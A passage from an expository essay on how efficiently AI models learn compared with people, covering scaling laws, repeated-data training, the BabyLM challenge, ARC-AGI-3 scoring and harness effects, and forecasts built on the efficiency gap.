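The starting point matters more. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often use far more to get a small model that is cheap to run. By the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter is about a fifth of the size of the compute-optimal one and needs 21 times as much data to reach the same loss. Starting from that smaller model, unlimited size would cut the data needed about 180-fold, compared with 8.5-fold from the compute-optimal one. Patel's figures for the largest models, 5 trillion parameters and perhaps 100 trillion tokens, come to 20 tokens per parameter,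 so his calculation suits those models. For smaller models, a good part of the gap with people comes from developers' decision to save on running costs.

The calculation also holds everything else fixed, including the architecture, the training method, the kind of text and the single pass through the data, and it extends the curve to sizes that nobody has tried. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula is poor at predicting the loss of large training runs from small ones, and gets worse as the difference in computation grows. So 8.5 is a rough estimate of what size alone would do for one family of models, and a different learning method could do better or worse.

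### Going over the same text many times

Researchers have started to drop the assumption that a model trains on each text only once, because companies can buy computation much faster than people write new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, a little less than Patel's estimate of a person's lifetime supply. They wanted to know how low the loss could go with unlimited computation.

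Repeating the text and adding parameters soon made the models overfit, meaning that they learned details of the training text that didn't carry over to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues found two remedies. They strengthened weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual setting, and the loss then fell steadily as the models grew. They also used ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated by extrapolation that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble with no limit on the number or size of its models.

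In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) achieved a larger saving in training data, using 100 million tokens and a network of 1.8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of the network after every two passes through the text, then raised the learning rate so that the next copy would settle on a somewhat different solution. Later copies also learned to imitate the predictions of the copy before them. The final prediction was a weighted average of the copies' predictions. After 960 passes in total, the loss was as low as a standard recipe would reach with about 12.9 times as much text.

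More computation doesn't automatically help. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that under an earlier recipe for repeated data, the loss starts to rise again at a fairly modest compute budget. That recipe uses a version of the Chinchilla formula with an extra penalty that grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, so an infinitely large model that repeated its data would have infinite loss. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run and added ensembling. This cut the loss from 3.35 to under 3.20, reducing the model's uncertainty about each token by about 14%.

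These savings have different baselines, so they shouldn't be multiplied together or by 8.5. The largest is a little over one order of magnitude, while the headline gap is about five. They do show that standard training had left easy savings unused, since text used to be plentiful. It is unclear whether they make the models more like people, because a child hears most sentences once and nobody knows how often the brain goes over them again. The same uncertainty arose with EfficientZero's imagined practice.

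### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model sees in training, counting repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives this year's limits as a billion words for the main track and 100 million for the smaller one, enough for ten passes through the data. The 2026 edition adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

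The models do best at grammar. The usual test checks whether a model gives "The cats sleep" a higher probability than "The cats sleeps". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on a large set of such pairs as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. If the threshold is this kind of grammar, most of the gap between the amount of data a child needs and the amount a language model needs disappears.

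The gap widens again when the tests require knowledge of the world. On EWoK, a similar test of everyday knowledge, most of the 2025 models scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that reached 59.5%, the best score in the 100-million-word track when the paper appeared. Charpentier and colleagues also report that the models fell short of both people and the large Llama model on a set of language-understanding tasks. They cite a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when speakers break the rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant.

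Progress isn't steady either. In 2025 the winning entry for language tasks in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4, lower than the 63.0 scored by the best version of the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline.

Some entrants have tried to give models the other advantages that Frank suggests children have. In one track, a larger model corrects or scores what the small model writes, as a parent might. So far this has worked less well than ordinary training on text. Images haven't helped either, since no entry in 2024 or 2025 beat the organisers' own image-and-text models. These results are weak evidence about what matters to children, because the feedback and images are crude substitutes for a parent and a room full of objects, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the format in which they supplied the images held entrants back.

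Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, doubt that the competition reveals much about children. They find that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally remain below human level on tests of syntax, and that making the text more like what children hear has mixed effects. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks used no speech directed at children. Ordering the text from simple to complex, which partly mirrors children's experience, hasn't consistently helped. Bazin and colleagues also object to repeated passes over the text. The organisers had defended them by arguing that people can revisit in memory what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a strong assumption about how children learn, and that the organisers didn't justify it.

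Wilcox (2025), writing about the first round, had already accepted part of this criticism, concluding that human-scale data can teach a model robust rules of language, but not yet by means that are plausible for a human mind. The result still matters for the old dispute over whether children need inborn rules of grammar, because models that start without any can learn much of grammar from 100 million words, whether or not children learn it the same way.

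### Learning from the prompt

In 2023 Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of language could at best produce incoherent text, and that they had no in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. BabyLM's results suggest the claim about incoherence was too harsh, but the claim about in-context learning has held up better. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace some tests that require extra training with tests that only use a prompt, but found that the models had seen too little text for this to work reliably.

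They cite evidence that the necessary circuits, called induction heads, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. That much text is about 10 to 20 times what a person encounters by adulthood, a far smaller ratio than 200,000. But continuing a repeated pattern is a very low threshold, and a child who learns the rules of a board game at school does much more.

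In-context learning may be the closest match for an adult learning a new skill. Someone who learns a card game from its rules already knows how to see, read and count. A pretrained model also draws on what it already has when it learns to use an unfamiliar programming tool from its manual. The language models that won levels of unfamiliar games about as quickly as people did also learned with fixed weights. Both learners fall under weak transfer if counting starts at the beginning of the new task.

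The match is imperfect because what a model learns from a prompt is lost when the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it as text or trains the model on it. An adult remembers the card game and can get better at it for years. For skills that take months to master, training that changes a model's weights may be the fairer comparison.

Patel argues that models do badly in that comparison even after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, he writes, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

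This argument is hard to dismiss, because both learners have already learned a great deal, so neither evolution nor childhood can easily explain the difference. But Patel's evidence is job listings and the revenue of companies that sell training data. It shows how much data AI companies buy, which may be more than a model needs, since a company that expects to sell a skill to millions of users has good reason to buy more than the minimum.

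Kim and colleagues have some evidence that the minimum is lower. They gave a pretrained model further training on mathematical text. Training an ensemble with repeated passes over 4 billion tokens produced better results than ordinary training on all 73 billion, which they put at a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But 4 billion tokens is still about 15 times the language a person encounters by adulthood, and a student needs only a few textbooks.

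A more direct test would use a programming language invented after the model's training ended. Researchers would give experienced programmers and the model the same manual and exercises, and plot success against the number of exercises attempted. They would test the model twice, once with its weights fixed and once with training after each exercise. They would count its repeated attempts at each exercise as well as the number of exercises.

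## ARC-AGI-3: counting actions in unfamiliar games

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 new video games that avoids several problems with the Atari comparisons. About ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, whereas Atari's usual baseline comes from one professional tester who had practised for two hours. Neither people nor AI systems get instructions, and their scores depend on how few actions they need.

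### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players may have up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, and they have to work out both what these controls do and what the goal is (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

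The designers assumed only "core knowledge", a psychologists' term for basic expectations that don't depend on schooling or culture. Players can expect objects to persist and collide, shapes to have an inside and an outside, things to fall or bounce, and some objects to pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues had to hide cues like these in their platform game. But some conventions remain in ARC-AGI-3. The game *ls20* gives the player three lives, an idea people learn from other video games.

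The designers also wanted games that were new and hard to win by luck. They considered two games too similar if one program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They aimed for random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although its chance of winning the first level of *ls20* is 1 in 355.

Luck had been a problem in a trial version of the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the best agent in that trial scored 12.58% and took 255,964 actions. It learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise explored more or less at random. ARC Prize adapted the idea of counting actions per level from Tsividis and colleagues' work on EMPA.

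ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on another 55 and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so public and private scores aren't comparable.

### From actions to a score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

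Here h is the human baseline's number of actions and a is the AI's. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking, writing code and simulating moves are free. (The technical report's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.)

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 earns (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 earns (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. The designers squared the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. Without the square, the two AIs would earn 50% and 10%.

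In the official tests, ARC Prize saves money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, and an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a human scores 0% for the level instead of 1%.

Agents with very different abilities can also get similarly low scores. An agent that wins every level of every game but takes five times as many actions as humans scores 4%. If the games have six levels each, an agent that plays the tutorial levels well but never gets past them scores about 5%.

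That is because later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. If an agent matches the baseline on the first four levels, needs twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth, its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 21 ≈ 54%

A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficient play on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one, though it can make up for a slow level. An agent can therefore score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a score of 100% as matching or beating it on every level. For example, an agent that takes 20% more actions than the baseline on level 5 and earns the maximum of 1.15 on the other five averages 104%, which counts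 as 100%.

### Which humans set the baseline

ARC Prize says 458 people took part in its study, while the figure in the technical report is 486, across 414 candidate games. Participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. If fewer than two people finished a game, the designers revised it or left it out.

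At launch, ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that every game had been finished by at least two people in testing, not that a typical person could finish them all.

The human baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second-best of ten first-time players as the baseline and gave no credit for beating that player. The organisers had excluded the best player to avoid basing the standard on a fluke, but they then found that luck could still matter a great deal. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made the lowest action count impossible to achieve. ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the cap from 100% to 115%.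 It estimates that the changes added about half a percentage point to both human and AI scores.

The median covers only people who finished the level in question. If four people finished, the baseline is the third-best, and if five finished, it is also the third-best. Those who gave up or ran out of time don't affect it, and ARC Prize's own completion table shows how many there were. These are some of the 25 public games:

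| Game | Plays | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r11l* | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| *tu93* | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| *tr87* | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| *lp85* | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| *sp80* | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| *bp35* | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

In *sp80*, at least ten people completed the first level, five completed the fourth and two completed the sixth and last. The baseline for the last level is the number of actions taken by the slower of those two players, and that level has six times the weight of the first. The baseline therefore comes from fewer and more successful players on the levels that count most towards the score. A median over everyone who tried would not give a number of actions, because most people never finished.

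OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. That figure is a better baseline than 100% for judging whether an AI plays as well as a typical member of the public. The median finisher is a reasonable standard for what a capable person can do.

Even the 48% may understate what people can do, because many didn't try for long. Players could spend at least 20 minutes on a game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes. A person stuck on a hard game could earn $5 sooner by moving on to an easier one. The organisers excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but motivation still varies among the rest.

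### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The best score was 0.37% under the original rule and 0.50% in the technical report, which uses the median as its baseline. Six months later, scores were much higher. The table gives scores on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
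| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that links a model to the game. It determines what the model receives after each move, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses in the table. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and leaves the model to write its own notes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter in December.

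Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still an eightfold improvement in about two months, so the article's title overstates the harness's role.

### What the harness changed

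OpenAI had already found that the standard harness lowered its models' scores. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

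The effect was even larger for Astra. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. The adapter score is 34 points above Astra's best result in the standard harness, which it reached at maximum effort. A model set to do no reasoning should have little reasoning to preserve, so the gain here probably came mostly from better handling of the long history, though ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

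Memory is a contextual variable in the sense used for animal experiments. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, a handicap that none of the people in the study faced. OpenAI identified this obstacle and removed it without giving the model any information about the games. This kind of evidence should persuade a sceptic that the earlier low scores understated what the models could learn.

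Chollet largely accepted this. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue" and asked companies to report settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result but still believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should succeed in the standard harness.

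Other harnesses provide more than memory. In *Schema* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness checks the program against every past move, uses it to search for a plan, and stops carrying out the plan at the first wrong prediction. EMPA uses a similar loop, but its hypotheses are in a language that its designers wrote to suit the games, whereas the pretrained model in *Schema* writes the rules in ordinary code.

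On the public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in a standard coding harness to 99.2%. Zeng and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time while Claude Opus 4.8 played the ten games with the highest human action counts. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% when the model described its theory in prose instead of code, and 52.4% when plans continued after a wrong prediction. In that last version, 58% of the actions came after a failed prediction in the same plan.

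Zeng and colleagues did much more than restore a model's memory, because they also supplied a method of investigation that the human players had to bring themselves. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%, using an agent system called AVO. The 30% matches the model's official score on the private games, while the 100% comes from the public ones, so AVO may not account for the whole difference.

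Early harnesses did not always transfer to new games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of *tr87* but left it at 0% on *bp35*. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as evidence that specially built harnesses don't help with unseen games. But a smaller share of people finished *bp35* than any other public game, so its difficulty may partly explain the result.

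### Seeing the game or planning the moves

People see a coloured picture, while models in the official tests receive the same grid as text, with a value for each cell. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception, not planning, limits models on ARC-AGI-3. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of *ls20* with four kinds of input. The human baseline for that level is about 10 actions.

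| What the model received | Actions taken |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6 |

Banwait reports this as a single trial, which makes the ranges hard to understand and the smaller differences meaningless. The failure with numbers is more striking, but that test also needs to be repeated. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone and won in six actions after reading a briefing that explained what each object did and how the game worked. Players are supposed to discover these things themselves, so the test doesn't separate seeing the objects from learning the rules.

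Banwait's larger experiment gives the theory less support. An agent called Sarbloh played the public games with and without automatic descriptions of their geometry, scoring 63.5% with them and 59.4% without. If perception were the main obstacle for this agent, the descriptions should have helped more.

The ARC Prize Foundation had argued from the Duke result that perception was not the limit, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the usual text format once it had the right strategy. That argument is weak too, because the Duke harness let the model run code to extract information from past screens, which could have helped it perceive the game. Astra's result is better evidence, because Astra solved nearly everything with the adapter, which ARC Prize describes as a change to the model's memory, not to how the game appears. Reading a grid as text may still be a serious handicap for weaker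 models.

The offline competition also suggests that no single obstacle explains the scores. Sarbloh scored 16.53% there. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with the same open model and the same limit of nine hours on one graphics processor. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Frieder credits the result to the combined effect of many design and training choices.

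### What a low action count says about learning

Astra's 99.9% came from a run at high effort. In the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as few actions as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

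The score doesn't count the thinking between actions. A model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, just as EfficientZero could practise in imagination without using up its two hours of Atari. People can think ahead too, but they had a time limit and a bonus for finishing, but none for using few actions. For them, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Part of Astra's advantage may therefore come from a difference in incentives, since people had reason to save time rather than actions. Researchers could test this by paying another group of people for using fewer actions and giving them no time limit.

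The comparison also falls under weak transfer, so it leaves out Astra's pretraining and a person's earlier life, and doesn't measure how efficiently the model or the person acquired their prior knowledge. It does show that a pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar game from as little interaction as a successful human player needs, which many people doubted in March.

Some of that knowledge could be closer to the test than the designers intended. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models had trained on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. It cites Gemini 3, which used the benchmark's numbering of colours although nobody had mentioned the benchmark or the numbering in the prompt. Because ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from its public ones, a model can't succeed just by memorising solutions. But a company could train a model on thousands of invented games and teach it good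 habits for exploring. The model's action counts would be accurate, but by Chollet's definition its score would be weaker evidence of intelligence because it had more relevant experience.

Comparing costs gives a very different result from comparing actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize calculates that it paid people roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. If people finish private games as often as public ones, that comes to about $35 per finished game, about a tenth of the per-game cost of Astra's 99.9% run.

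ARC Prize also estimates the energy the players' brains used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. With nine games per session, that is 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price is about 500,000 times as high, but the ratio compares a company's price for a service with the cost of electricity alone.

Frieder's agent allows a closer comparison. If its graphics processor drew 600 watts for the full nine hours, the electricity would cost about $1.08. That is 2 cents for each of the 55 games, about 30 times the figure for the brain. This estimate leaves out the rest of the computer, and the agent scored well below Astra. Still, most of the factor of 500,000 comes from which costs are included and which system is running, so it doesn't measure how efficiently silicon can learn.

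Both the organisers and critics are cautious about what the scores mean for general intelligence. When the benchmark came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). After scores did rise rapidly, ARC Prize called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, unlike most real-world problems. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, was impressed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the games, but wrote that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

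### Other unfamiliar games

Other new games help show whether the result depends on ARC-AGI-3's format. The language models in Botos and colleagues' study had already won levels of unfamiliar games in about as many steps as people. Zeng and colleagues also tested Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games from August 2026. In one game, the player asks whether chosen strings of symbols obey a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Careless guessing soon uses up the player's lives, so choosing informative questions matters more than in a game that allows unlimited mistakes.

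At least one person had solved each DiG-bench game on the first attempt. The best model the benchmark's designers tested won 71.4% of the games, and 40% of those at the two hardest of the seven difficulty levels. On the 21 public games, Astra with a basic harness won 11 at medium effort and 19 at maximum effort. With Schema, it won 19 at medium effort and all 21 at maximum. Schema also cut the number of lives lost at medium effort from 96 to 34, which suggests that the model was learning from fewer mistakes rather than just persisting for longer.

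MazeBench tests exploration over a much longer period. Players collect gems, and an agent may take tens of thousands of actions. With Schema, Astra collected as many gems as the median of the 50 best human players. Zeng and colleagues say the harness reaches human-level performance on all these benchmarks, but the human standard differs between them. ARC-AGI-3 uses the median player among those who finished a level, DiG-bench uses whether anyone could win, and MazeBench uses a group chosen for its high scores.

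## From an efficiency gap to a forecast

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI and even train one from scratch. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AGI isn't close. Both think today's algorithms lack something fundamental that lets people learn from little data. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* at first called their conclusions nearly opposite. Byrnes replied that they looked very compatible to him. His reply is reasonable, because an algorithm that needs little computing power to run can still be hard to find.

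Getting from a gap to a forecast takes four steps:

1. A gap remains when the learners have comparable inputs, instructions and earlier experience.
2. The gap comes from the learning algorithm, and not from the model's size, the quality of the data or a developer's decision to save money.
3. The gap keeps AI from reaching some stated milestone.
4. The gap will close at some rate.

Someone who is 70% confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 24% confident of the whole chain.

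Forecasters rely on these steps to different degrees. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts the first two steps but applies the third only to some kinds of work. Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), accepts that a gap exists and expects AI systems that do AI research to close it.

| | Gap when matched? | Due to the algorithm? | What it blocks | How it closes |
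|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes | AGI, until someone finds the algorithm | No rate given, but little hardware needed |
| Bouchard | Yes | Yes | AGI | Not soon, since nobody knows how |
| Patel | Yes, at least a thousandfold | Yes | Robots and jobs full of new problems | Unclear |
| LessWrong essay | Much smaller than it looks | Partly | Neither automation nor dangerous abilities | Known kinds of method, more computation |
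| Forethought | Yes | Yes | May delay automated AI research | Quickly, once AI does the research |

### Whether the algorithm is to blame

In a 2026 conversation about Google's Gemini models, one of the company's AI leaders called human learning "a thousand times better than current LLM learning". The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* credits the line to Noam Shazeer, but Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, was also in the room, and the edited transcript's speaker labels aren't fully reliable. It credits the same joke about having twins to two different people.

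The speaker compared a billion words in a human lifetime with the "trillions" that a model reads. A billion is five times Patel's estimate for a person by adulthood. Against the 40 trillion tokens behind one recent model, even a billion words would imply a 40,000-fold gap. The speaker defined the level of performance only loosely, as "roughly similar capabilities", and a colleague objected that evolution had pretrained people. The thousandfold figure is an expert's round number for raw data, and it doesn't establish the first step because the learners being compared aren't matched.

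Byrnes does try to match them in his argument about the teenage driver, by counting the teenager's earlier life. He adds that if an existing general algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after similar experience, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did.

The essay's author replies that such a model might be too big for a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the servers that run leading language models have about 1,128 gigabytes. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is several thousand times as large as the car's network. A company limited to a small network must compensate with more data. This is a good explanation of why Tesla needs so many miles, but it doesn't explain why nobody has trained a large model in a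 data centre and shown that it learns to drive a simulated car in 30 hours. The author concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a good model of the world.

Size explains less for language. By the Chinchilla formula, making a compute-optimal model as large as the brain would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5. Byrnes admits that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He also objects to crediting machines with savings from replayed experience. A person lost in thought mostly stops attending to the senses, so for people, imagined practice replaces real data instead of adding to it.

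The essay predicts that developers will close most of the remaining gap by using more computation, with methods that already exist in some form. For example, the agent Dreamer 4 learned a simulator of the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised inside the simulator and became the first agent to collect diamonds without having interacted with the real game, outperforming agents that had used 100 times as much data. In another case, researchers trained a language model to write one document from a related one, then used it to produce extra training text. This text produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced.

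Some savings in data need no extra computation, though. The essay also describes a language model that first trained on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. It then learned from ordinary text about one and a half times as fast as a model trained from scratch. The essay treats this as one of the easy gains that will run out. That may be right, but the trade of computation for data is only a pattern among known methods. Byrnes is talking about a method that nobody has published, so neither side has a decisive result.

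### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the brain differently in a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI with "biological anchors". She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, was the computation that a human brain performs from birth to about age 32. She assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds:

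10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

This was a starting point, and Cotra allowed for early AI systems being less efficient than brains. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only about 5%. Her more heavily weighted anchors assumed that a roughly brain-sized network would need as much data as machine learning trends suggested. The lifetime anchor is therefore close to a forecast that assumes no efficiency gap, while those other anchors account for the gap.

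AI companies have since trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 36 times the lifetime anchor. Llama 3.1 did not transform the world, so that much computation was not enough to do so with the algorithms of 2024.

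The two totals also suggest that a brain uses far more computation per word than a language model. By age 18, a brain working at Cotra's estimated rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second has performed about 5.7 × 10²³ operations and encountered about 210 million words, which is 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per word. Llama used 2.4 × 10¹² per token, about a thousandth as many. This fits the LessWrong essay's view that learning from little data takes a lot of computation. But most of a brain's activity goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and Cotra's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

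Byrnes's forecast depends on that estimate being too high. A good gaming card can do something like 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second. Over Cotra's billion seconds it would perform 10²³, a tenth of the lifetime anchor. An AGI could run at human speed on one card only if it needed no more than a tenth of the computation that Cotra attributed to the brain. Byrnes says that his guess about how much useful computation the brain does is his main reason for expecting AGI to need little computing power, and that sample efficiency plays a smaller part. The essay's author thinks that training will need at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer card offers, and that governments will therefore still be able to regulate AI by controlling large computers. Working out which of a neuron's activities matter for thinking might settle this disagreement, but measuring how many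 words a child hears won't.

### What the gap would block

A learner can be very inefficient and still reach a milestone if data is easy enough to get. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank in the strategy game *StarCraft II* after training on about 18 years' worth of human games and playing itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. The self-play ran in simulation, so DeepMind could make up for the inefficiency with more computation. Waymo's driverless taxis still can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, but they have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver.

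Patel applies the same reasoning to office work. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model can be, because the company spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

Suppose a company spends $50 million on expert examples and training to teach a model one skill. If customers use the skill 100 million times, the training costs 50 cents per use. If they use it only 100,000 times, the training costs $500 per use, and a human may be cheaper. If the examples and training cost a thousandth as much, the rarely used skill would also cost 50 cents per use. A gap in sample efficiency therefore protects rare and fast-changing work from automation much more than it protects common work.

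The forecasters largely agree about this. The LessWrong essay says that AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it always remained 100 times less data-efficient than people. People would keep the work that costs more to automate than it pays in wages and changes faster than anyone can retrain a model. Patel thinks software engineering is one of the jobs that keep raising unfamiliar problems. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, largely because AI will complement their work. He thinks the gap matters most for robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI has not learned to do complex, open-ended physical tasks from millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

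### How long a thousandfold gap would take to close

The simplest way to get a date is to divide the gap by a rate of progress. If algorithms become g times as efficient every year, a gap of size G closes after

t = ln G ÷ ln g years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in 3.9 years and a millionfold gap in 7.7. The time grows with the logarithm of the gap, so squaring the gap only doubles the time.

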